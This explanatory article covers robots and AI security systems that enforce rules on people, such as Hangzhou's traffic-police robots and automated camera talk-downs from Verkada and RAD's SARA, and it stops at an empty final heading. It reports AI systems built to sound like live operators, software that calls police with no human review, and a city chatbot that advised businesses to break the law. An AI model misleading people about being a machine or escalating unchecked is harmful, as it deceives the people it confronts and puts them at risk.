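# Machines that give orders: humanoid robots and talking AI systems that enforce rules on people

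## What does it mean for a machine to have authority over people?

Machines that give orders are robots, cameras and computer programs that check whether people are following a rule and, if they aren't, tell them so or start a penalty. Police forces, security companies and public agencies all use them. Some are humanoid robots, which have a roughly human upper body on legs or wheels. Others are networked AI interfaces, which are cameras, speakers, screens or phone lines through which a remote AI system talks to people.

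A simple case is a robot at a street junction in Hangzhou, in eastern China. The robot, which is 1.88 metres tall, uses cameras to spot electric-bicycle riders without helmets and politely asks them to wear one. It cannot stop a rider who ignores the request and rides away. Reuters, which described the robot in August 2026, reports that it works from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control.

Whether that robot has authority over the rider depends on which part of the enforcing it does and whether the rider has any duty to listen to it. In ordinary speech, people don't distinguish between the two.

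### From rule to consequence

Enforcing a rule involves a series of steps called the enforcement chain. A person or machine has to detect what someone is doing, classify it as a breach, warn them, refer the case to an authority or impose a penalty, and, if all else fails, compel them to comply.

In Hangzhou, detection means that cameras and radar register a rider at the junction. Classification means that software labels what the sensors picked up, such as a bare head and an electric bicycle, and therefore a violation. A camera may capture the head clearly while the software mistakes a dark helmet for hair. This causes a false alarm, a report of a violation or threat that did not occur.

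SUPCON Information, the company that developed the robot, told Reuters that its software recognises violations with more than 95% accuracy. That sounds like very few false alarms, but the number depends on how common the violation is. Suppose 10,000 riders pass, 500 of them bareheaded, and the software gets 95% of each group right. It correctly warns 475 bareheaded riders. It also warns 5% of the 9,500 who are wearing helmets, which makes another 475. Half of all the warnings would be false alarms. (The real share could be much lower or higher; an overall accuracy figure doesn't settle it.)

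Warnings can come in stages. According to People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026), the Hangzhou system gives a rider three reminders. If the rider still has not corrected the fault, the system sends a record to an early warning centre run by the city's traffic police. A fixed series of responses like this is called an escalation ladder. On a private building site, the last step might be a siren or a call to the police.

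Popa (2026) writes in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, an article for a technology news site, that the robots issue no penalties and detain nobody, and that a person at the centre decides what happens next. Popa reads Chinese law as allowing only officers to compel people. A referral can also be a request for help. HuffPost Greece's *Ρομπότ τροχονόμος στη Κίνα* describes a pilot project in the Chinese city of Changsha in which a robot gives spoken warnings to riders without helmets by itself but alerts police officers to accidents and quarrels.

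One machine need not carry out all of these steps. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, points out that some patrol robots carry software that detects an open window or a person in a restricted area. A guard can take over from there. A parking warden may notice a car and photograph its number plate, leaving software to classify the car by checking the plate against a list of permits. A speed camera can start a penalty without having warned anyone.

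A machine can also warn people without detecting whether they have broken a rule. 許 reported in *深圳機械人交警首次路口執勤* that in February 2026 a robot in traffic-police uniform stood at busy junctions in Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, and played a loop of messages about helmets and red lights to everyone who passed, with or without a helmet.

A machine can even perform only the last step, the use of force. In 2016, police in Dallas attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman after negotiations had broken down. The officers had done all the detecting and judging themselves. Saying that a machine "enforces" a rule therefore means little unless one knows which of the steps it performs.

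### Getting compliance and having a right to it

De facto authority is the power to get people to comply, whether or not that power is justified. Legitimate authority is a justified right to give orders that people have a duty to follow. An impostor in a convincing police uniform may have de facto authority over everyone on a street but no legitimate authority. If a crowd ignores a real officer, the officer has legitimate authority over them but no de facto authority.

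A reporter for People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, watched the Hangzhou robot tell a rider that he had gone past the stop line. The rider moved back at once. This is one example of de facto authority, but an unclear one, because the deputy head of the local traffic squadron was working at the same junction and talking to the reporter at the time. The rider may have complied because of the robot, because of the officer, or because he had only just noticed the line.

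Where the law requires a helmet, a rider has to wear one whether or not a robot reminds him, so the reminder only repeats an existing duty, much as a road sign would. A police officer can change what drivers have to do, for example by waving them through a red light. The Hangzhou robot makes the same gestures, but only in time with the traffic lights, so it adds nothing to what drivers already have to do. Machine orders raise a harder problem when they create new duties, and theories of legitimate authority differ on what could justify that.

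### Messenger, decider, author

A machine that gives an order may be relaying a person's decision, making the decision itself under a rule that people wrote, or enforcing a rule that it wrote.

The Shenzhen robot of February 2026 was a messenger, repeating words that people had chosen. An officer who speaks through a drone's loudspeaker also uses the drone as a messenger, even though the order is aimed at one person.

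In March the same robot came back with vision software and began deciding which riders to correct, although people still wrote the rules. When it detected a rider without a helmet or past the stop line, it blew a whistle, gestured and gave a spoken correction.

The role of a rule's author is easiest to see when the rule changes. Beijing used to encourage people on electric bicycles to wear helmets. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing to Introduce Changes to Regulations on Administration of Non-Motor Vehicles* announced that helmets would be mandatory for riders and passengers from May 2026, with warnings or fines for those without one. A camera above a Beijing cycle lane would have recorded the same bare heads in April and June, but however good the camera was, they became violations only because people had rewritten the regulations.

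It is hard to find a machine that writes a whole rule for people to follow, but machines have long set parts of rules. On some English motorways, software lowers the speed limit as traffic builds up, so a driver doing 60 miles an hour can start breaking the law because of a calculation made a minute earlier. Engineers and officials approved the formula in advance, so the software sets a number within a rule that people made.

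Deciding and authoring also overlap. A ban on loitering does not specify how many seconds of standing still amount to loitering, but software that enforces the ban needs a number. Whoever picks 30 seconds or five minutes has written part of the rule. If the system learns the threshold from data, perhaps nobody knowingly wrote that part. The Longgang traffic police told 許 that their robot can keep training its recognition and persuasion on data it gathers at the junction. This training might only make the robot better at telling helmets from hair, but it could also change what counts as stopping over the line.

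### Where people remain

Most of these systems involve people in their operation. A remote operator watches through the machine from elsewhere and can steer it or speak through it. In Chula Vista, California, operators in a control centre have flown police drones to emergency calls since 2018, and officers on their way to the scene can watch the video on their phones.

A human in the loop must approve a decision before it takes effect. In Hangzhou, the robot's record leads to no penalty until someone at the early warning centre acts on it. A human on the loop watches while the system acts by itself, and can step in. At the same junctions, the robot issues warnings unprompted while traffic-police teams monitor the machines from a central platform and can send them elsewhere. Because the same robot has a human in the loop for penalties and on the loop for warnings, a maker who advertises "human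 oversight" should say which steps it covers.

Isaacs and colleagues treat autonomy as a spectrum for similar reasons. At one end, an operator drives the robot, perhaps with automatic help avoiding obstacles. Further along, under supervisory control, the operator sends the robot to a place, monitors its progress and overrides it if necessary. Under what they call executive control, the operator sets only a general goal, and some robots can patrol this way without supervision. The same robot may have more autonomy for some tasks than for others.

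Leaving a decision to a person does not guarantee that it will be made carefully. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A clerk with 200 flagged riders to process before lunch, for example, might approve every file without opening the photographs, and riders flagged by mistake would be fined with a person's approval. Popa suggests that leaving the decision to people sidesteps the question of what happens when an autonomous system identifies someone wrongly, but the question remains if the person doesn't check the system's output.

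Suppose the fined rider had in fact been wearing a helmet. The clerk relied on software the department told her to use, the manufacturer met the accuracy target in its contract, and the police chief bought an approved product. When harm is done through a machine and no person seems fairly to blame, there is a responsibility gap.

### How machines took over the chain

In 1868 London put up a gas-lit traffic signal outside Parliament, and a constable turned it by hand. By the 1920s timers were running electric signals, so a machine controlled when drivers had to stop. The signals applied to everyone at the junction, and the police still had to catch those who ignored them.

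Speed cameras added detection and classification. Britain installed its first fixed ones in 1992. The camera measured a car's speed and photographed the car if it was above a set threshold. The driver received no message at the time, but staff later developed the film and posted a notice to the owner.

Loudspeakers then let camera operators warn a particular person. In 2006 Middlesbrough, a town in north-east England, fitted speakers to some of its street cameras, and the following year the Home Office backed similar schemes in about twenty areas. A control-room operator who saw someone drop a can could tell them, in front of everyone on the street, to pick it up. A spoken warning like this to someone on camera is called a talk-down. A program can also deliver a talk-down, but in Middlesbrough a person always did it.

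More recently, machines have begun to speak using large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to compose new sentences. This lets a machine answer a question without a scripted reply, as the Hangzhou robots do when tourists ask the way. The robots also fit their warnings to the individual. *劝导交通违法23万余次 这位“交警”又有新技能* (骆 and 李, 2026) describes one asking a man in grey to step back behind the stop line and a woman in orange to cross quickly. The language model may not have composed these warnings, since a fixed phrase with a blank for the colour could produce either one, but no operator was choosing whom to address.

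| | Detects | Classifies | Warns | Refers or penalises | Compels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light, 1920s | Police | Police | Machine, to everyone | Police and courts | Police |
| Speed camera, 1990s | Machine | Machine | Nobody at the time | Machine records, staff send the notice | Police and courts |
| Loudspeaker CCTV, 2000s | Operator, through the camera | Operator | Operator, through the speaker | Operator | Police |
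| Hangzhou robot, 2026 | Machine | Machine | Machine, to one person | Machine refers, a person decides | Police |

Machines' role in compelling people has hardly changed in a century. Police have used robots to apply force, as in Dallas, but ordinary rule enforcement still ends with an officer or a court.

### Why a voice and a human shape might matter

People may react differently to a talking robot than to a road sign, even when both state the same rule. It is easy to assume that a sign is meant for others, but a robot can single someone out by mentioning their grey jacket, and everyone nearby can hear it. The robot can also give reasons or make threats, and if it understands replies, it can respond to excuses. These features could also backfire, because people may learn to ignore a robot that gives a wrong warning or warns them four times in a week without consequence.

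A human shape could add to a robot's authority, mostly by association. The Hangzhou robot wears a police cap and a reflective vest on a body modelled on the city's traffic officers, although it moves on four wheels. Shenzhen Government Online describes the Longgang robot as strikingly human from a distance. A rider who takes it for an officer at 50 metres may brake before noticing the mistake, and one who isn't fooled may still assume that officers are watching through it. The effect may be different up close. The same account describes pedestrians stopping to photograph the robot as a local celebrity, and people may find it hard to take orders from something they have just posed with.

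## What can humanoid robots do on police duty?

Hangzhou's traffic police put 15 robots on the streets on 1 May 2026. The robots direct traffic, correct riders and pedestrians, and help tourists find their way. The model, which SUPCON calls the T2, weighs 98 kg and has a touchscreen, two seven-jointed arms and a four-wheeled base.

The police helped develop it. According to People's Daily Online, the team began in June 2025, studied 28 junctions, collected more than 1,200 hours of traffic data and upgraded the design four times. One robot first appeared in the city's Binjiang district at the end of 2025. Several more worked at a half marathon in March, and the full squad started in May.

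A robot's work depends on where it is stationed. Global Times' *China’s first robot traffic police squad begins operations, highlighting tech-driven management* (2026) describes the robots beside West Lake, where tourists gather, as mainly giving directions, and those at large junctions as mainly looking for violations.

### A shift at a junction

The robot uses cameras and radar to look for riders without helmets, electric bicycles carrying passengers, vehicles over the stop line, and pedestrians crossing on red or standing in the road. All of these are visible from one spot within a few seconds, and detecting them doesn't require identifying the person or working out what they intended. Working out who caused a collision would be much harder.

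Until September, each robot could watch only one side of a junction. *“杭警智行”交管机器人升级版上岗* (王 and 李, 2026) describes an upgraded robot that faces east to send electric bicycles back behind the line, then turns west to hurry pedestrians over the crossing. It can also plan a route between positions, and it stops for obstacles and waits for the lights before crossing a road.

The robot stores eight arm gestures, including stop, go straight and turn left, that follow Ministry of Public Security standards. A data link connects it to the traffic lights. When the light changes, the robot plays the matching gesture, so it doesn't have to analyze the traffic.

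*新型交管机器人亮相申城* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) describes a July pilot in which two robots instead used cameras to read the traffic lights. A robot like this could work at a junction without a data link, but if it mistook a red light for a green one, it might wave riders into crossing traffic.

Tourists can press a button on the Hangzhou robot's screen and ask for directions. Its language model combines the request with live traffic and location data to suggest a route. Since September, the robot has had a microphone that filters out street noise. It can also answer in English and ask a follow-up question if the request is vague. Wrong directions might send a tourist to the wrong bus stop, which is much less serious than a mistaken accusation.

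### Three reminders, then a record

The robots give three reminders and then make a record for the early warning centre, a procedure that suits people who stay where they are. A rider waiting at a red light with his front wheel over the line could easily hear all three reminders before the light changes, but a rider crossing on green without a helmet may be out of earshot after one. The software also has to recognise that it is warning the same rider each time, or the count would start again. To fine a rider, the police would first have to identify them, perhaps from the bicycle's number plate.

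Police officers showed the first step on a stage in Beijing in July. *“杭警智行”交管机器人亮相全国舞台* (王, 郑 and 李, 2026) describes a presenter pretending to cross on red. A robot made the stop gesture and asked the "comrade in grey" not to run the light. When he stepped back, it gave him a thumbs-up and thanked him. The scene was rehearsed and the offender cooperated, so it shows how the robot is meant to work but not how often it succeeds on a street.

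### How much the squad has done

State media, the manufacturer and the police have given figures for the squad. The police figures appear in LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026), among other places.

| Published | Source of the figures | Warnings since 1 May | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | People's Daily Online | Over 25,000 | 647.7 hours of service; over 2,000 public enquiries |
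| August 2026 | SUPCON, to Reuters | Over 170,000 | Recognition accuracy above 95%; over 40% fewer monthly cases of helmetless riding and stop-line crossing |
| September 2026 | Hangzhou traffic police, in LaPresse | Over 230,000 | Over 11,000 services to the public; 30–50% less pressure on officers at main junctions in peak hours |

The June figures are hard to interpret. Divided among 15 robots, 647.7 hours is about 43 hours each, or roughly five days' work, although the squad had been out for eight weeks. The figure might cover only some of the robots or some of the days. It might also count the time the squad as a whole was on duty, which would be about 11 hours a day. Each robot gave a warning roughly every minute and a half if the figure adds up the robots' individual hours, or about every 23 minutes if it counts the squad's time on duty.

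The later totals also imply a much faster pace. The squad gave about 25,000 warnings in its first eight weeks and then about 145,000 more by some point in August, which is at least five times as many per day. The robots may have worked longer hours over the summer, or SUPCON may have counted differently. With nine hours of work a day, the September total comes to one warning per robot about every five minutes.

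The nine-hour figure comes from *劝导交通违法23万余次 日均在岗9小时以上 杭州这位“交警”又有新技能了* (骆 and 李, 2026), which reports that the robots start at 7.30 a.m., recharge at midday and finish at 6.30 p.m. State media have also said that the squad monitors junctions around the clock, which can't be true of robots that stop work in the early evening.

If correct, SUPCON's claim of a 40% fall would matter most because it concerns what riders do, not how often a robot speaks. Reuters could not verify any of the company's figures, and the Hangzhou traffic police did not respond to its request for comment. A fair test would compare violations before and after the robots arrived, both at their junctions and at similar junctions without robots. A separate camera would need to count the violations, because a robot that learns to monitor more directions will detect more of them even if riders behave the same. The accuracy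 figure has similar limits, and SUPCON acknowledges that strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can affect the sensors.

The savings in police time are more plausible, since a robot can replace an officer who would otherwise spend the morning correcting cyclists. In Tongxiang, a smaller city in the same province, a police officer told 魏 and 顾 (2026), in *升级版机器人交警“上岗”世界互联网大会乌镇峰会*, that a junction that used to need two or three officers now needs one officer and a robot. But these estimates come from police forces that are promoting their own projects, and the Hangzhou force helped design its robot.

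SUPCON told Reuters in August that nearly 50 of its robots were working in about eight cities and that it expected almost 200 by the end of the year. That appears to be the latest public count, so it isn't clear whether the expected growth is happening. In the same month, 赵 and 何 (2026) reported in *交警机器人在20多个城市上岗，现场看它如何指挥交通* that more than 20 cities had traffic-police robots. That total must include other makers' machines, so it doesn't show whether SUPCON's fleet is growing.

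### Wuhu and Changsha

Wuhu, in the eastern province of Anhui, had a robot on duty by January 2026. AiMOGA, a robotics company backed by the carmaker Chery, built it. Xinhua's *AI-powered "RoboCops" take up traffic duties in Chinese cities* (2026) describes it standing on a traffic island and telling a cyclist to leave the motor lane. Like the T2, it gestures in time with the traffic lights and moves to a new position on command. It can also identify illegally parked cars.

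The Changsha pilot is newer and smaller. In November 2026 a single robot began work at a junction in the city's Wangcheng district, where it reminds riders to wear helmets and tells them to keep out of the motor lanes. The head of the company that makes it said it was there to help officers, not replace them. *交管机器人在望城街头“上岗”！* (Wangcheng District, 2026) presents the pilot as one of the first parts of a planned showcase for robots in city management, so the district has its own reasons to want it to look successful.

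None of these robots can stop, fine or arrest anyone. They lack the legal authority, as Popa explains, and they are also physically limited. A cyclist can leave a T2 behind by pedalling through a gap, because the robot halts for obstacles and waits for a green light. Officers still deal with accidents, serious violations and emergencies.

Some police forces want the robots to do more. Shanghai plans to have them help officers with enforcement at the scene. Xinhua's *Robotic traffic police commander debuts in south China's Shenzhen* (2026) lists alcohol checkpoints, first response to accidents and evidence collection as possible later uses. These tasks would involve the robots more directly in penalizing people, though an officer could still make the final decision. They would also require more physical ability than pointing and turning.

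### What humanoid bodies can do in late 2026

The fastest humanoid robots can now outrun people. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, Tiangong Ultra won a 100-metre final in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. But running on a prepared track is a poor guide to ordinary work, which has much more modest requirements.

China has published its first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect in April 2027. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (Beijing Daily, 2026) explains them with help from 鄂磊, whose centre led the drafting of the part on movement. A robot must be able to walk steadily at 1 metre a second or more on flat ground without a load. Its sensors must update its data on its joints and posture at least 200 times a second, and it must recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. If these updates come too slowly, the robot bases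 its corrections on an outdated posture.

The standards for hands are a better indication of how far the technology has to go. A robot should be able to pick up a rigid object with one arm in at least 90% of attempts, and a soft or fragile one in at least 85%. 鄂磊 describes these thresholds as minimums, so the best robots presumably do better. Still, a robot that only just passed could fail to pick up a driving licence one time in ten. The traffic robots avoid this problem because their main tasks are talking, watching and gesturing.

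iXBT's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) describes an international standard for testing walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. Shared tests are useful because manufacturers otherwise choose their own conditions. Two companies can both claim that a robot sorts a certain number of parcels an hour while counting different things, and neither number would reveal how the robot copes with a torn parcel.

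Robots are least reliable in situations their makers didn't rehearse. Traditional factory robots follow fixed rules and produce the same result each time, whereas humanoids that do several jobs rely on AI, whose behaviour is harder to predict. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* mentions one humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Robots made by Agility, an American company, already work in a car-parts factory, but inside a Plexiglas cage.

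A traffic junction falls between the factory and the restaurant in predictability. The road markings and traffic lights don't move, and SUPCON's robots move only between positions that people have chosen in advance. But a child might hang from a robot's arm, or a driver might stop to argue. SUPCON says it has tested the robots for thousands of hours, including in school zones, rush hours and bad weather, but the number of hours doesn't show how often a robot failed or needed an officer's help.

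It can also be hard to tell whether a robot is acting by itself. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots chatted with guests and served drinks while people elsewhere helped to control them, and many guests did not realise it. A remote operator could make a traffic robot seem just as intelligent. SUPCON says that its robots work without remote control, which is believable because their range of tasks is narrow. But a video of a robot politely correcting a cyclist wouldn't prove it, because a person with a microphone could be speaking through the robot. A record of every time someone took control would be better evidence.

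A robot's battery life depends heavily on whether it has legs. The T2 gets through a working day with a midday charge, and the Tongxiang robot can stay on duty for more than eight hours. Shanghai's robots go to their own booth at the junction to charge when they run low. Legged robots generally last for less time, partly because two-legged robots use their motors to balance even when standing still. Unitree, a large Chinese manufacturer, has advertised about two hours for its G1, a child-sized model from 2024.

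### Why the police robots have wheels

Reuters quotes no explanation from SUPCON for its choice of wheels, but safety would be a good reason. An emergency stop brings most machines to rest by cutting their power, but cutting the power to a robot balancing on two legs can cause an accident. Michele Silva, a safety engineer, told Mint that a humanoid stopped this way could fall over and crush someone.

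Some police robots are 1.78 metres tall. If one fell over like a stiff pole, the top of its head would hit the ground at about 7 metres a second. China's new standards recommend that humanoid robots move no faster than 0.5 metres a second near people. A falling robot would hit someone standing beside it earlier in the fall, when it was moving more slowly, and it would hit less hard if it bent its knees. But some humanoids weigh about 90 kg, and people on a crowded pavement have little room to get out of the way.

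Manufacturers are trying to make falls safer. Neura Robotics, a German company, makes a two-legged robot that weighs about 80 kg. Its founder says that if a knee stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. That should help if enough of the robot still works to control the collapse.

International safety standards don't yet adequately cover machines like this. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control physical machines, lists separate standards for industrial robots and for robots that provide personal care. One technical specification for robots that work beside people limits how fast a robot part can move when it touches someone. The limit depends on the moving mass, the area of contact and the stiffness of the body part it hits. This rule suits a moving arm better than a whole robot falling over. The survey also notes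 that completing a task doesn't prove a robot is safe, and that assessors have to examine the whole system where it will operate.

The International Organization for Standardization is developing a standard that deals with falling. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, with publication due around May 2028. They had trouble agreeing on what counts as a humanoid, since some have wheels and the number of limbs varies, so they decided to cover any robot that needs continuous control to stay upright, including two-legged and four-legged ones. The standard is for industrial robots, so a police force that wanted to send a walking robot into a holiday crowd would still need to show that it was safe there.

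A robot on a wide wheeled base stays upright when the power goes off, as long as its weight remains above the area between its wheels. The Tongxiang robot's makers moved from three wheels to four this year, and the police say it is now more stable. If the wheels are evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 30 cm, the nearest edge of the supporting area is 15 cm from the centre with three wheels and about 21 cm with four, so a four-wheeled robot can tilt further before it tips over.

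A 98-kg robot on wheels can still run into someone or trap a foot, and kerbs and steps limit where it can go. Those are fairly small disadvantages for a machine that spends most of its day standing on level ground beside a road. Security is a more general weakness of networked robots, and Sárosi (2025) found in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* that researchers had studied it less than physical safety.

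At least one police humanoid, Hangxing No. 2, walks on two legs instead of using wheels. On 1 November 2026, these robots worked at four points around the start of the Hangzhou Marathon, which had 36,000 runners. They warned pedestrians about unsafe crossings and made traffic gestures. Hangzhou's traffic police developed them with the company DEEP Robotics. *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the robot model they are based on can withstand heavy rain and temperatures from −20°C to 55°C.

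DEEP Robotics (2026) argues in a press release that a human-like design lets the robot work in streets without changes to the roads. This helps where there are steps or high kerbs. But a weatherproof casing doesn't prevent falls, and one well-staffed race day is a much easier test than the months of daily shifts the wheeled squad has worked.

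## How do talking cameras and security robots confront people, and do they work?

A company can make its security cameras give orders by adding loudspeakers and software. One program can speak through every camera a customer owns, whereas Hangzhou needs a robot at every junction it wants to cover. Most of these systems are on private property, where they enforce the owner's rules, such as a ban on being in a car park at night.

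Security companies have offered talk-downs for years, but a person in a monitoring room did the talking. Software can now handle every step, from detecting a stranger to calling the police.

### How an automated talk-down works

Verkada, an American maker of security cameras, released an automated talk-down, or spoken warning, in February 2026. The software first has to detect a person in the picture. Such software usually scores each human-looking shape by how likely it is to be a person and reports only those above a threshold. A low threshold may lead the system to mistake a coat hanging on a fence for a person and issue a warning, but raising it may cause the system to miss someone crouching in the dark.

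The software then matches what the person is doing to a rule for the site. The customer draws an area on the camera's picture and picks a trigger, such as entering the area or staying in it for a certain time. One set-up in Verkada's manual, *Configure AI-Powered Deterrence*, starts the warnings as soon as someone enters and raises an alarm if they are still there after a minute. Another waits 15 seconds before warning anyone outside a building, so that employees can walk in undisturbed. The customer decides how long counts as loitering, though busy customers may just use the times in the manual.

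About three seconds after the trigger, the speaker plays a message that the customer approved in advance. If the person stays, AI models write a new warning that follows from the last one and, if the picture is clear enough, mentions the person's clothing. Speech software reads it aloud.

Next, the system has to assess how the person responded. In Verkada's manual, the next message depends on whether the movement or loitering continues. The manual describes no step in which the software processes a spoken reply, so a cleaner who shouts that she is waiting for her lift home would get the same final warning as a thief who says nothing.

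Verkada (2026) gives an example of the full escalation ladder for someone loitering outside a property after hours:

1. A reminder that this is private property and that the person should come back during business hours.
2. A warning that mentions the person's red hoodie and backpack and tells them to leave before the alarms go off.
3. A final warning, which ends with "I'll have to take immediate action".
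4. An alarm. Depending on the customer's settings, this can start a siren and strobe light, put a human agent on the loudspeaker, alert the customer's security team or send for the police.

With the manual's one-minute setting, the alarm starts 57 seconds after the first message. Someone walking at a normal pace covers about 80 metres in that time, which is enough to leave most yards. A person on crutches, or someone who was asleep and has to pack up their bedding, may need longer. Verkada's *Announcing AI-Powered Deterrence* (2025) lists people sleeping on a business's property among those the system could deter.

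Better cameras won't prevent every mistake, because even if a camera correctly detects a person in a back yard at 9 p.m., it can't determine whether the owner invited them. Alarm.com, another American security company, sells a similar product, and its manual, *AI Deterrence (AID) Autonomous Audio Response Service*, recommends pausing it during parties, deliveries and gardening work. The company also advises against using it in places with many passers-by. If a yard gets one burglar a year and the owner forgets to pause the system for a party of 20, nearly everyone it threatens that year will be a guest.

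### SARA and the monitoring room

In an ordinary monitoring centre, staff review clips that cameras have flagged, speak to whoever is at the site and decide whether to call someone. The American security company Robotic Assistance Devices (RAD) has launched SARA, software that it says takes over all of these tasks (The Monitoring Association, *RAD Launches SARA™, the AI-driven Speaking Autonomous Responsive Agent*). SARA can contact up to three parties at once, such as the site manager, a guard and the police, and give each a different message.

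The two products differ most in how they handle calls to the police. In Verkada's system, human agents can check the video first. SecurityInformed, a trade news site, reports that two versions of RAD's SARA verify alerts, speak to people and respond without human input, while a third assists a human operator. Police called by one of the automatic versions may be responding to an incident that no person has reviewed. A false alarm can lead armed police to confront an innocent person, as happened at Kenwood High School in Maryland after software mistook a bag of crisps for a gun.

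RAD claims that SARA cuts the cost of monitoring by more than 90%. It has also published a case study of OneWatch, a monitoring centre in Indiana. SDM's *AITX's RAD Case Study Details SARA's Agentic AI-Powered Transformation of Dealer's Operations* (2025) summarises the study's main claims, which are that false alarms fell by 85% and that SARA's voice interrupted a theft at a construction site. OneWatch is an authorised RAD dealer, so neither company is a neutral source.

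The 85% figure also doesn't measure how many intruders the software misses. A program that discarded every alert would reduce false alarms by 100% but miss every intruder. SARA's *Autonomous Security Intelligence*, a product page hosted outside RAD's website, shows a sample report in which the software receives a motion alert, checks three cameras, attributes the movement to a deer and closes the case. If the software had mistaken a person for a deer, nobody would have known unless something went missing.

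SDM's *RAD Introduces RAM to Expand Agentic AI to Existing 3rd Party Cameras* (2025) describes a module that connects SARA to a building's existing cameras, even if RAD didn't make them. Cameras that have been silent for years could one day tell people to leave.

### Robots with a person behind them

Undaunted, a start-up in Atlanta, puts robot dogs in apartment complexes and on construction sites. In a video that WSB-TV (2026) broadcast, one of the robots tells two teenagers suspected of looking into parked cars that the area is restricted and orders them to get back. The teenagers run away. Bryan Dinner, Undaunted's founder, told the station that a person speaks through every robot, although the robot looks as if it is acting alone.

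The person operating a robot dog can be far away. Proctor reported in *AI-powered crimefighting dog 'Beth' patrols Atlanta apartment complex* that an operator in Bogotá, Colombia, watched over Beth, one of the first dogs. Operators also watch the fixed cameras, then steer the dog to wherever it is needed.

A human operator can listen to an explanation and change their mind. Dinner told the radio station 97.1 The River that the operator walks the dog up to someone, tells them that what they are doing isn't allowed, and can then talk with them. The operator can also be a witness. When Atlanta police answered a call about a suspicious person in the early hours of 22 May 2026, they were able to talk to the operator of a robot at the scene, WSB-TV reported.

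A trial in Malaysia divides the work similarly. The Straits Times' *Robot security guard reports for duty at KL's bus terminal* describes a wheeled robot that began patrolling Terminal Bersepadu Selatan, a large bus station in Kuala Lumpur, on 19 June 2026. When its software detects a smoker or an unattended bag, it alerts a controller, who can send a guard or give instructions through the robot's speaker. A false alarm at this stage takes a few seconds of the controller's time, whereas in Verkada's system the person on camera hears the first warning before anyone has checked it.

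| System | Who or what speaks first | Who or what decides to call for help |
|---|---|---|
| Verkada | Software | The customer's settings, with human agents able to check |
| SARA, automatic versions | Software | Software |
| Undaunted's robot dogs | Remote operator | Remote operator and monitoring staff |
| Kuala Lumpur bus station | Controller | Controller |

### Software or a person?

Companies that sell automated warnings try to make them sound human. Verkada uses a range of realistic voices so that the system will feel like a real agent watching and speaking, and it can change the voice for each incident. Alarm.com wants its warnings to seem to come from a live operator. People are likely to make the opposite mistake with Undaunted's dogs and think they are dealing with a machine when they are dealing with a person.

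There appears to be no published test of whether people can tell the software's voice from a human agent's. Asking the voice a question might help, since Verkada's manual describes no way for the software to answer. But silence wouldn't prove much, because a human agent might be busy or unable to hear. Verkada's *Agent Talk Down* explains how human agents can use the same horn speakers after an alarm, so someone might hear software for a minute and then a person, with nothing to mark the change.

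Mistaking automated software for a person can matter a great deal. A woman who has collapsed in a car park and hears a voice mention her red coat will reasonably think that somebody can see her, and may call out for help. Software that doesn't process replies would still tell her to leave. An alarm might bring a human agent a minute later, but only if the customer has set it up that way. The phrase "I'll have to take immediate action" is also misleading, because it may come from software and the action may be a siren.

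New York City has proposed a rule that would make companies disclose when they use automated customer service and let customers speak to a person (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The rule probably wouldn't cover a talking camera that confronts trespassers, because they aren't customers.

### What spoken AI does well and badly

Language models are good at producing clear, polite sentences that fit the situation, in many languages. Verkada's intercoms, for example, support ten languages when translating between a visitor and the person who answers. A security guard who speaks only English could use one to learn that the man at the gate has come to repair a leak.

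A system can play a prepared message quickly, but even Verkada's three-second delay lets a walker go about 4 metres and a cyclist perhaps 15. Replying fast enough in a conversation is harder, because people usually answer each other within a fraction of a second. Many systems have to convert speech to text, compose a reply and convert the reply to speech. If that takes two seconds, the person may start talking again and the software may lose track of whose turn it is. Some newer models process sound directly, which shortens the delay.

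Outdoor noise interferes with both the spoken warning and the person's reply. Alarm.com lets customers boost the volume of its warnings but cautions that this can distort them, so a louder order may be harder to understand. Microphones pick up traffic and wind along with the reply.

Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some accents and dialects than with others. In 2020 researchers at Stanford University tested programs from five large technology companies on recorded interviews. The programs got about 35 out of 100 words wrong for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. Newer programs are generally more accurate, but their error rates can still differ between groups. In a talk-down, the people the software misunderstands most would have the most trouble explaining why they are allowed to be there.

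A system can also recognize every word correctly and still get the rule wrong. For example, New York City launched its MyCity chatbot, which answered in writing, in autumn 2023 to help business owners look up regulations. The Markup's *NYC's AI chatbot tells businesses to break the law* (2024) reported that the bot told employers they could take some of their workers' tips and told restaurants they could refuse cash, although the city had required businesses to accept it since 2020. The bot was also wrong about the minimum wage and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

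The city responded by adding a disclaimer telling people not to treat the chatbot's answers as legal advice. It also improved some answers and seems to have limited the questions the bot would take. Problems remained, and in January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving, putting its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to an update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

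A restaurant owner could check MyCity's advice before acting on it, but someone ordered off a public footpath by a loudspeaker at night has less chance to look up where the property ends. Verkada reduces the risk by letting customers set the first message, but AI writes the next two. It would be safer to let the software choose only from statements a person had approved, though it would then be worse at answering unexpected questions.

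### The record of American security robots

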